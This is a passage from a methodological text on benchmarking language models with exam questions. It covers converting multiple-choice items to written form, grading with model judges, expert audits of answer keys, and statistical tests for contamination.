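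The filter in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* kept 62.81% of the questions in one collection and 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Lasik and colleagues filtered much more strictly, and their published percentages imply that only about 1,770 of their 38,431 questions became open-ended. A written benchmark therefore contains a different selection of questions, more of which have short, definite answers. A fair comparison of the two formats has to use the same questions in both.

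*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, lets a model rewrite only the final question of the stem, without adding terms or changing the difficulty. No model can follow the last instruction completely, because removing the options already changes the difficulty. The ban on new terms can also make a question ambiguous. In the networking item, the options made it clear that the question was about IPv4. Without them, the stem has to mention IPv4, because a candidate could otherwise answer /122, which gives a block of 64 addresses in IPv6, the newer version of the protocol with 128-bit addresses.

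Items with several correct statements need extra information when converted to written form. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), the model Qwen-Plus converted 1,050 items about industrial knowledge. If the original item had several correct statements, the written question includes the number of points the answer should contain. This number is a hint, but without it a model could not determine how many points to give.

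The reference answer for the networking item is /26, and the list of equivalents should include 255.255.255.192, the same prefix written as a subnet mask. The maker also has to decide how to grade answers such as "a block of 64 addresses", which shows the right reasoning but doesn't give the prefix length.

### What happens when the options change

Several experiments compare two versions of the same question. Most of them keep some kind of choice, which makes the answers easy to mark.

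The largest is the one by Lasik and colleagues. They collected questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, including English versions of some exams. Software found 26,077 questions, or 68%, that suited one of four changes:

- In questions like the one on chemotherapy, the model has to name every true statement without seeing the combinations.
- In questions with options such as "answers A and B are correct", the team deleted those options and asked for all the correct answers.
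- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaced the key.
- The open-ended questions lost their options altogether.

The table shows how the best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, did on the first three changes in two of the Polish-language exams.

| Change | Graduates' exam, original | Graduates' exam, changed | Specialists' exam, original | Specialists' exam, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
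| Name every true statement | 84.0% | 62.8% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| Choose every correct option | 82.5% | 55.3% | 71.5% | 43.3% |
| "None" replaces the key | 88.3% | 52.8% | 74.2% | 39.1% |

Across all the exams, these changes lowered the model's score by 31.0 points in Polish and 28.5 in English. The team did not test the leading commercial models, whose scores might have dropped less.

Stricter marking accounts for part of the fall. If a model has an independent 90% chance of judging each of three statements correctly, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Some of the rest seems to have little to do with medical knowledge. When Gemma 3 12B had to name the true statements in the graduates' exam, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 2.6% in Polish, but only from 63.0% to 41.3% in English. Random guessing on a question with three statements would be right about one time in seven, so the model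 was probably failing to give its answers in the required form.

Even ordinary multiple-choice scores depend on such details. An earlier prompt for these exams included a sample answer, "Correct answer is B". Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the models to valid answers. The average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%.

Replacing the correct option with "none" produced the largest falls in the table, which are also the hardest to interpret. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) made the same change to 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was the right choice in 68 of them. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1 fell the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.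 The other four models, all now old, fell by 16 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, so a fall suggests that it relies on familiar patterns.

That conclusion goes too far. Medical exams usually ask for the best option available, and a model that has learned this may pick the least bad option when the best one is missing. In addition, "none" is the correct answer to every changed question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Lasik and colleagues found a similar tendency in MediPhi-Instruct. When "none" replaced the correct answer on the graduates' exam, the model's score rose from 33.5% to 61.0% in Polish but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% in English. The team attributes the difference to a learned preference for the "none" option.

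It would be better to replace a distractor with "none" in some questions and the key in others. Zhao and colleagues did this for MMLU-CF, and scores on the questions they changed fell by about nine points.

Almost a third of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check, presumably because another option became defensible once the correct answer was removed. Lasik and colleagues used software to change thousands of questions and don't mention a similar check. "None" may therefore be the wrong answer to some of their questions, and a model with good medical knowledge would lose marks on those.

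Milder changes reduce accuracy less. Ul Haq and Cabot tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that had passed all 30 sample exams for software testers. They changed questions that each model had answered correctly in six ways, and a certified tester confirmed that the meaning had stayed the same. GPT-5 got 482 of 515 changed questions right (93.6%) and Gemini got 471 (91.5%). Twelve of GPT-5's 33 errors were on questions in which irrelevant options and a "none of above" option replaced all the original ones, and only three were on questions in which synonyms replaced words.

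These scores could only fall, because the models had answered every original question correctly. Asking the unchanged questions a second time would have shown how many mistakes a model makes just because its answers vary between attempts.

### Asking for more than recall

Converting multiple-choice questions to written form is weak protection against leaks on its own, because a model that has memorized the answer to a leaked question can often write it as easily as choose it. Rewording is weak for the same reason. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, go further and create new questions that require applying the same knowledge to a new case.

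They first labelled 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, including KMMLU-Pro, and found that 61.1% could be answered by recall alone. They then chose source questions that needed at least some application. For each one, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules behind the answer and wrote harder questions based on that list. Questions at the lower of the two target levels require judging whether a rule fits the case, and those at the higher level require deciding which of several competing rules applies.

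In networking, for example, a /26 has 62 usable addresses. A recall question asks for that number. An application question could describe an office with 61 computers and a router on a /26 network, and ask whether there is room for a printer. There isn't, because all 62 addresses are taken, but a model that has only memorized "50 hosts need a /26" would have to work that out.

Kim and colleagues generated 1,964 candidates and kept 287 after automatic checks and human review. With the list of facts, 1.9% of the candidates needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it.

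The team had new questions at both levels for 30 source questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.3% on the lower level and 81.7% on the higher one, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. The Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7%. The team also reran all 287 questions with the necessary facts in the prompt. Every model except the weakest then scored at least 83.3% at the lower level, but more errors remained at the higher level. Adding statements about how the facts relate to one another raised accuracy at the higher level by another 2.9 to 15.3 points.

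Supplying the facts separates missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. It should also remove much of the advantage of having memorized them, which makes the method promising for material that may have leaked. But the team kept only candidates that a small model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong, so the new questions may be harder than their sources for reasons unrelated to application. They are also still multiple-choice, so the options still give hints.

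### Grading short answers

A program can easily grade a multiple-choice letter, but grading written answers requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. The table compares three ways of grading the networking item, with /26 as the reference answer.

| Written answer | Exact match | Search for "/26" or "255.255.255.192" | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| /26 | right | right | right |
| 255.255.255.192 | wrong | right | right |
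| A 26-bit prefix | wrong | wrong | right |
| /25 or /26 | wrong | right | wrong |
| /26, which is 255.255.255.224 | wrong | right | wrong, because that mask is a /27 |

When grading written answers, exact matching rejects some correct ones, and searching the text for an accepted answer passes some incorrect ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends using a model judge to compare each answer with a reference answer. According to the paper, multiple-choice scores and judges without a reference both agree poorly with human grading. The rankings of several models also change significantly when a judge matches their written answers to a reference.

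Questions with several parts need a rule for partial credit. If the item reads "A /26 network has __ addresses, of which hosts can use __" and a model writes 64 in both blanks, it gets half the marks if each blank counts separately and none if both must be right. Ul Haq and Cabot gave half the marks for one of two correct options, while Lasik and colleagues gave none. Either rule is reasonable, but comparing a model's score with a human pass mark only makes sense if people took the exam under the same rule.

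Other judges give marks on a scale, such as the five-point grades for Cert-QA. Averaging these marks can hide serious errors. An average of 4.5 could mean that half the answers got a 5 and half got a 4, or that one answer in eight got the lowest mark and the rest got a 5.

Lasik and colleagues tested a simple right-or-wrong judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against six medical experts. The experts graded answers from four fairly small models. Of the 743 graded answers left after exclusions, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270.

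The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.649. With the numbers above, this implies that the judge and the experts agreed on about 84% of the answers. The judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts had rejected and rejected about 33 that they had accepted.

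Errors of this size push scores toward the middle. The judge accepted about 16% of the wrong answers and rejected about 15% of the right ones, so a model with true accuracy t would get a score of

0.85t + 0.16(1 − t).

A model that was right 90% of the time would score 78%, and one that was right 20% of the time would score 30%. This assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. The judge might make fewer or different errors on answers from strong models, which the experts did not grade.

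A doctor then reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with a unanimous panel of seven AI judges. Three of these had outdated answer keys. In 20 of the other 71, the model had answered a valid reading of the written question, but not the reading the key was based on. Most of these cases arose because the deleted answer options had shown what the question was about. Three of the questions had asked for a false statement, and the models made one up. In 19 of the 20 cases, the expert accepted the answer and the AI judges rejected it.

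In another 14 cases, the answer was right but included a mistake in an unnecessary detail, like the wrong subnet mask in the table. The experts rejected all 14 and the AI judges accepted them. Clearer instructions to the judges could fix this disagreement, but fixing the ambiguous questions requires better conversion to written form. Ambiguous questions may be less common than they seem, because 13 of the 20 cases came from one expert whose grading the team had found unreliable.

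### Grading long answers

Essays and case studies, such as those in the CFA mock exams, need a rubric, which divides the marks among several criteria.

Fan and colleagues put more work than most into checking a model that grades long answers. Their benchmark has 2,841 open questions with reference answers. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training refined the grading instructions on a sample of answers, and the team then tested whether various models could replace a human grader. Among single models, only commercial ones such as GPT-4o and very large reasoning models did consistently well. Some combinations of open models, such as Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-V3, also passed when the team used the lower of the two scores.

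The final judge uses the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. This limits the effect of one judge scoring answers too high, for instance those from its own developer's models, but it cannot correct a mistake that all three make.

A judge without this kind of preparation can be badly wrong. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the 2025 exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a case and need at least 50 of 100 points to pass. The official examining committee graded the three scripts. GPT-4o also graded them, using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis. Each cell below gives the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

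| Criterion and maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment, 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions, 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts, 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic, 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language, 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total, 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three scripts that the committee failed. Most of the difference in scores comes from the points for law and facts. GPT-4o gave each script 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, even though the committee found that the models had misapplied provisions and cited some that don't exist. GPT-4o's scores also understated how much worse Bielik's script was. The best and worst scripts were 29 points apart in the committee's marking but only five apart in GPT-4o's.

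Karp and colleagues say that the scripts looked professional at first glance, even to the examiners, so GPT-4o may have given them marks for appearance. But the experiment used only three scripts. It also had only one committee, so it doesn't show how much two sets of examiners would have differed, and the examiners probably knew that models had written the scripts. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Fan and colleagues got much better results from it with carefully tested instructions, though on different questions. The Polish result is a good reason to test a model judge before using it, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how wrong such judges usually are.

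The exam also had a multiple-choice part, on which GPT-4.1 scored 74%, compared with 37 points on the written part. Comparing these scores reveals little about the effect of the format, because drafting a judgment is a different task from answering questions about the law.

### What a fall in score means

A model may do worse on the written version of a benchmark because it no longer gets hints from the options, because the written questions are harder, or because the grader rejects good answers. It may also have memorized something that no longer helps, such as the letter of the correct option. A single pair of scores is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

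*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark of questions about images, five models scored between 67% and 87% when given options but between 30% and 34% when they had to write their answers. Qwen2.5-VL went from first place to last. When strong and weak models score nearly the same, the most likely explanation is a problem with the written questions or the grading. Many questions may have had good answers that differed from the reference answer.

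Extra comparisons can help to separate the causes:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The options without the stem | how much the options give away by themselves |
| Expert and model grades for the same written answers | grading error |
| Results of qualified people on both versions | the change in difficulty for people |
| Results on exposed and unexposed items, each in both versions | the effect of memorization |

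The last comparison needs a group of items that the model cannot have seen. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% in multiple-choice form to 70% in written form on old, public items, and from 80% to 65% on new ones. The drop is five points larger on the old items, which could be because memorization helps less in written form. This inference holds only if the two groups are otherwise equally sensitive to the change of format.

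A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the original items, leave another copy untouched, and test both copies in both formats. Sun and colleagues used this design for reworded questions, but none of the paired experiments above did. Measuring fidelity alone would not be enough, because removing the options also changes an uncontaminated model's results. Even if both copies lost the same amount when the options were removed, the leak might still have raised the trained copy's scores, since a model can use a learned answer in both formats.

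The Polish exams allow a rough comparison between exposed and unexposed items. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from the fall 2023 exams. For the graduates' exam, 169 of 194 pages had the same question, and 36 also had the correct answer. For the specialists' exam, they found no page with both a question and its answer. If much of the drop in scores after the options changed came from models no longer being able to use memorized answers, the drop should have been larger on the graduates' exam. But the two strongest models lost about the same on both exams. Qwen3.5-122B lost 30.8 points on the graduates' exam and 31.5 on the specialists', and Qwen3.5-35B lost 32.2 and 32.1. Most of the weaker models lost more on the graduates' exam, but they had also started with higher scores there, so they had more points to lose.

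## What expert checks find, and how much they can guarantee

Rewording an item or removing its options can make its answer key wrong, and some items have a wrong key from the start. A model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. Subject-matter experts can find these faults, but many benchmark makers don't seem to consult them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, rated 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist and found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 of them. They worked only from public documents, so some benchmark teams may have run checks they didn't describe.

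### What the expert should check

An expert who reviews a finished item has five things to check. Networking items could fail each check in these ways:

| Check | How an item could fail it |
|---|---|
| The key is right | The item asks for at least 50 usable addresses and the key is /27, which has only 30. |
| Only one option is right | The options include both /26 and 255.255.255.192, which mean the same thing. |
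| The rule or product version is current | The item asks for the smallest block that can link two routers, and the key is /30. A standard from 2000 also allows /31. |
| The paraphrase kept the meaning | "At least 50" has become "at most 50". |
| The reference answer is complete | The written version accepts /26 but not 255.255.255.192. |

The third check is easy to forget because the item may have been correct when the examiners wrote it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports law and accounting questions that assume US rules without saying so, and machine learning questions whose answers are no longer correct. A reviewer should therefore note which country, year or product version the key applies to. For the fourth check, reviewers need both the original and the reformatted item.

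### Four ways to run a review

The quickest method is to show the expert the item with its key and ask whether the key is right. However, the expert may accept a plausible wrong key when they would have chosen a different answer without seeing it.

An expert who answers before seeing the key avoids this problem. If the two answers differ, either the item is faulty or the expert made a mistake, and someone has to find out which. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports that GPQA Diamond required two independent experts to answer each question correctly. This strict rule also excludes sound questions that are too hard for one of the experts.

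Two experts can also review each item separately, and a third person can settle their disagreements. The team should keep the original verdicts to measure how often the experts agree unaided. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) describes an audit of 200 questions by two reviewers who were not experts in the subjects. One reviewer's records list 47 questions with more than one right answer, while the other's list 31 and leave 25 questions unresolved. These figures include corrections that drew on the other reviewer's answers, so the unaided verdicts may have differed even more.

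Consulting the source document helps distinguish copying errors from examiners' errors. Gema and colleagues traced some faulty chemistry questions in MMLU to line breaks. Software had turned the second line of a question into option A and dropped option D. But sources can also be wrong or conflict with each other. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, one reference site supported the answer key, but a Transparency International survey contradicted it.

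These methods work best together. An expert can answer each question blind, then compare their answer with the key and open the source if the two differ. A second expert can do the same for the disputed items and a random sample of the rest.

### What audits of MMLU and KMMLU found

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, a set of 5,700 questions called MMLU-Redux. For each question, the experts decided whether the stem and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They consulted the original source when they could find it.

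"Are We Done with MMLU?" found faults in more than 9% of the questions it sampled. It estimates a lower rate for all of MMLU, 6.49%, because the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its sampled questions and a wrong answer in the key for about a third.

A later team relabeled MMLU's high school math questions, and its labels matched those in MMLU-Redux on 99 of the 100 questions the two sets share (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This is reassuring, but school math is among the easiest subjects to check, so experts in law or medicine might agree less often.

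Gema and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions changed how models ranked. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. However, only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound, and Llama answered 40 of them correctly (93%), one more than the models in joint fifth place.

In another of their examples, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions can't explain this drop, because at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, far more than the experts found even in virology. The 91% comes from a public leaderboard called HELM, so a difference between the two test runs is a more likely explanation.

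Hong and colleagues' figure of 7.66% for KMMLU measures something different from the MMLU estimate, though the two numbers are similar. GPT-4o, rather than an expert, checked for missing information, wrong notation and unclear wording, and a text-matching rule found questions that leaked their answers. The process did not check for wrong answer keys. Unclear wording was the most common fault, at 3.67% of questions, and the instructions counted even a spacing error as bad grammar.

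Hong and colleagues reviewed the questions for KMMLU-Redux, the cleaned version, themselves. For KMMLU-Pro they hired 23 annotators, who spent eight working days comparing the converted text with the official exam files and turning tables and pictures into text. This cost about $14,000. The annotators discarded questions for which the examiners had accepted several answers. Hong and colleagues argue that official keys made subject-matter experts unnecessary, but they took the questions for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and lawyers from two earlier benchmarks. For those 823 of the 2,822 questions, the reliability of the keys depends on how accurately the earlier teams copied them.

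The KMMLU-Redux team removed every question that at least four of seven small models got right, which was 38.6% of the total. This probably made expert review more important. When a question's key is wrong, few models choose the keyed answer, so the question tends to stay in the set. If 5% of the original questions had a wrong key and all of those stayed in, their share would rise to 0.05/0.614, or about 8%.

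*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies this effect in image benchmarks built from pictures a model had failed to recognize. The five most accurate models made between 42% and 48% of their errors on images that reviewers or model judges had flagged as mislabeled. Anyone who filters for difficulty, as Kim and colleagues did for KLEAR, should have experts check the remaining items.

### Teachers' rules for writing questions

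An item can have the right key and still be badly written. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had models check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use. The rules include putting a clear question in the stem, making the distractors plausible and avoiding "none of the above".

Questions from student exams broke fewer rules than questions written by crowdworkers or models, but they were also more likely to be on the web. The tool found 45% of the MMLU questions there, word for word or nearly so.

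Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more question-writing rules and 83% on the rest. Leaving out the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Balepur and colleagues conclude that writing errors can change rankings, since removing the same number of questions at random had less effect. But the remaining questions come mostly from a few exam-based benchmarks, and HellaSwag, one of the 12 benchmarks, had none left. The ranking may therefore have changed because the mix of subjects changed.

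The study's evidence on repairs is more useful to people who rework exam questions. Its judges flagged 22% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, where a model wrote the extra distractors, for having more than one right answer, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles, the key is "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing.

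Asking models to fix the faults didn't work well either. The team gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, each with a list of the rules it broke. The share of questions that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault. An expert should therefore check an item again after every repair.

### Why 90% agreement can be weak evidence

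Suppose two experts each review the same 200 items.

| | Expert B passes | Expert B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Expert A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 items, or 90%. But each passes 90% of the items, so even if they gave their verdicts at random they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier for model judges, is therefore

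κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

If each expert had rejected half of the items, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is low here because faults are rare and the experts mostly disagree about which items have them. Of the 30 items that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only 10.

If we assume that every rejection was right and that the experts spotted faulty items independently, we can also use the table to roughly estimate how many both experts missed. Expert B found 10 of the 20 faulty items that Expert A found, so B probably finds about half of them all. B found 20, which suggests 40 in total. The experts found 30 between them, so about 10 faulty items are among the 170 that both passed. If some faults are hard for anyone to spot, the real number is higher.

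In Balepur and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human verdicts on exam questions written by educators 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33. A program that never reported a fault would have agreed 93% of the time and had a kappa of zero.

Agreement also depends on the subject. Gema and colleagues compared three annotators' judgments in five subjects with many faults. Their kappa on whether a question had any fault ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic, where an expert can prove the answer.

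### What a clean sample guarantees

Experts can rarely read every item in a large benchmark, so teams often check a random sample. If a share p of all items is faulty, the probability that a random sample of n items contains no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. A team that finds no faults in 100 items can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3%. A benchmark of 2,000 items could still contain about 60 faulty ones.

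The table shows the 95% upper limit for other samples, with the number of faulty items it allows among 2,000.

| Random items checked | No fault found | One fault found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% (116 items) | 9.1% (183 items) |
| 100 | 3.0% (59 items) | 4.7% (93 items) |
| 300 | 1.0% (20 items) | 1.6% (31 items) |

When the expert finds no faults in a sample, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives nearly the same limit. All these figures assume that the expert never misses a fault. An expert who catches only half the faults could find none in 100 items even if the true rate were about 6%.

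The same reasoning applies to checks on the reviewers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that physicians agreed with an automated audit in all seven cases they reviewed. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be as low as 65%.

### Using models' answers to find faulty items

Checking a random sample of items measures how common faults are but finds few of them. To find more, a team can look for items with unusual results. Strong models normally do better than weak ones on a sound item. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may choose the right answer and be marked wrong, so their advantage shrinks or reverses.

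Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for items where success had little or no relation to success on the rest of the test. They flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Two licensed medical professionals checked the flagged MedQA items and found missing pictures, too little clinical detail, and options too similar to tell apart. In a benchmark built from Thai exams, scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three, which removed the right answer from the options.

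The method also found 16 faulty questions that an earlier audit of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, had missed. Many of the faults were in the grading. For one question, the grading program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". An expert who reads only the item and its key can't find such faults, so reviewers should also see some of the models' answers.

Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, which is more models than many makers of exam benchmarks test.

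Land and Bikel used a more detailed model of each item, in which the probability that a model chooses the key is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a very weak model chooses the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, the item is suspicious because the strongest models tend not to choose the key.

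They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key, excluding items whose best answer was a matter of opinion. However, they used GPT-5.4 to judge which keys were wrong, and it may make the same mistakes as other strong models.

Even by GPT-5.4's standard, the method found little more than half of the mislabeled or debatable items. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% (about 710) were mislabeled or debatable, but so were 3% (about 550) of the roughly 18,300 items it analyzed and did not flag.

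Other ways of flagging items have had mixed results. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic signals on 373 questions that MMLU-Redux's experts had labeled. Nine of the questions were faulty, and the signals found between two and four of them. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), experts reread 462 questions that a trial run had flagged. They found 350 sound and corrected 112, changing the reference answer in 78.

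An expert should decide whether to change the key of a flagged item. Land and Bikel point out that strong models sometimes agree on an attractive wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. If reviewers check only the items where strong models disagree with the key, they miss those where the models share the key's mistake, so the corrections mostly raise strong models' scores.

Flagged items also can't be used to estimate how common faults are in the whole benchmark. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents, acknowledges that the overall error rate remains unknown because the corrections came from questions on which one system had answered confidently and scored zero. A team with time for 300 reviews could check 100 random items to estimate the rate and 200 flagged ones to reduce it.

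### Wrong keys near the top of the scale

A few wrong keys hardly matter when models score 60%, but they matter a great deal when models score 95%. Let w be the share of items with a wrong key, t a model's accuracy on the sound items and h the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Its score is

S = (1 − w)t + wh.

If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly (t = 1, h = 0) scores 96%. A weaker model that gets 98% of the sound items right and matches 60% of the wrong keys scores 0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.60, or about 96.5%, so it ranks above the perfect model. It might match so many wrong keys because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, or because it has seen the answer key.

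If a model matches none of the 4% of answer keys that are wrong, those keys account for 4 percentage points of its measured error, whatever its score. For a model that scores 70%, that is 4 of the 30 points it loses. For one that scores 95%, it is 4 of 5, so wrong keys cause most of its apparent errors.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that once systems scored above 90% on a test of choosing the right meaning of a word, errors in the labels determined the ranking. Correcting the labels raised the leading language models' scores by ten points. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) concludes that scores within 3.5 points of the maximum on its own test can't be distinguished from a perfect result, because at least 3.5% of the labels are open to dispute.

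Wrong labels don't always change the ranking of models much. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, corrections raised the best model's score from 42.2% to 55.5%, but no model in the top ten moved more than one place. However, these models scored far below the maximum, and the differences between them may have been large enough to outweigh the errors.

A very high score can be evidence that the answer keys are good. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31% on the first German medical exam, excluding questions that IMPP had invalidated, so its answers differed from at most 0.69% of the remaining keys. Either few of those keys are wrong or the model has also learned the wrong answers.

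When models score above 90% on a benchmark, its makers should publish the scores with an estimate of the share of items that have a wrong answer in the key. If experts have checked only 100 random items and found no errors, wrong answers in the key could still explain all of a two-point gap between leading models.

### What an expert cannot certify

An expert can certify that an item is correct, but not that it is absent from a model's training data. The answer to the networking item is /26 whether or not any model was trained on that item. An expert who recognizes a question from a study guide learns only that the question was available to developers.

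Review can increase the exposure if reviewers paste items into a chatbot to check them. This sends the text to another company, and the verdicts no longer come from the expert alone. *Turkish MMLU Pro* says it did not establish whether its reviewers used AI. A benchmark maker can prevent this uncertainty by setting a rule on AI use before the review and asking reviewers to confirm they followed it.

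Expert review can still help detect contamination indirectly, because a model that often chooses keys known to be wrong may have learned them. Land and Bikel found that one model, which developers use to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. They treat this as a reason to investigate, not proof, because a model can also share the habits of the people or programs that made the key.

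## Testing finished models for signs of earlier exposure

Anyone who can send questions to a finished model can test it for signs that it has seen a benchmark, even if its training data is not public. Researchers can ask the model to recite the items, or look for higher scores on old items than on new ones. These tests can produce strong evidence of exposure, but a negative result is usually much weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed.

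### Asking a model to recite an item

In a recall probe, the researcher gives the model the beginning of an item, asks it to continue word for word, and compares the result with the original. A model that reproduces a long invented case history has almost certainly seen the text. Short items give less clear evidence. Given the networking stem and the first option, /25, a model could infer /26, /27 and /28 from the pattern without having seen the item.

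A test that asks a model to recite exam questions can miss earlier exposure. The model may have learned from a question that 50 hosts need a /26 without being able to reproduce the question, and it may paraphrase or refuse when asked for exact text.

*A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five chat products on 480 questions from China's 2024 licensing exam for pharmacists. The researchers first checked whether the models could reproduce 30 randomly chosen questions verbatim, and none could reproduce any. They then searched question banks, forums and social media for all 480 questions and found no complete set. They also asked the models where the questions came from, and none identified the source.

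Even if the models recited none of 30 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 9.5%, by the calculation used earlier for expert samples. They might therefore have been able to recite up to about 45 of the 480 questions, and they could have learned the answers to many more. Individual questions could be online even though the complete set isn't. Asking the models for a question's source adds little, since people may post questions on a forum without naming the exam.

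It is also unclear how private the questions were. Huang and colleagues say the questions have not been publicly released, but the team typed them in from an official guidebook published in March 2026, a month before the test. They acknowledge they cannot rule out exposure to fragments of the exam. Moonshot's Kimi scored highest, with 89.6%, and ChatGPT lowest, with 72.5%. One explanation the team considers is that the Chinese models saw more Chinese exam-style material in training, which would be legitimate training if the material did not include these questions.

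### Comparing items from before and after the cutoff

If a model has memorized old exam questions, it should do better on them than on questions written after its training cutoff. This comparison assumes the cutoff is accurate, the two sets are equally hard, and the later questions are really new. It also needs far more questions than most exams have.

Suppose a model gets 85% of 300 old items right and 80% of 300 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

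√(0.85 × 0.15/300 + 0.80 × 0.20/300) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the result is compatible with no leak and with a large one. If the true gap were 5 points, a test of this size would detect it little more than a third of the time.

The table compares larger and smaller sets at the same accuracy. The last column gives the true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

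| Items in each set | Standard error, in points | Gap detected 80% of the time, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| 300 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| 900 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Adding items doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new exams. If the new exam is 5 points harder, a test with 3,000 items only measures that difference more precisely. Candidates' results, such as IMPP's figures for the German medical exams, help only partly, because people and models find different questions hard. A better control is an open model whose weights were released before either set of questions. If that model scores 4 points lower on the new items, the tested model's 5-point drop is probably mostly due to difficulty.

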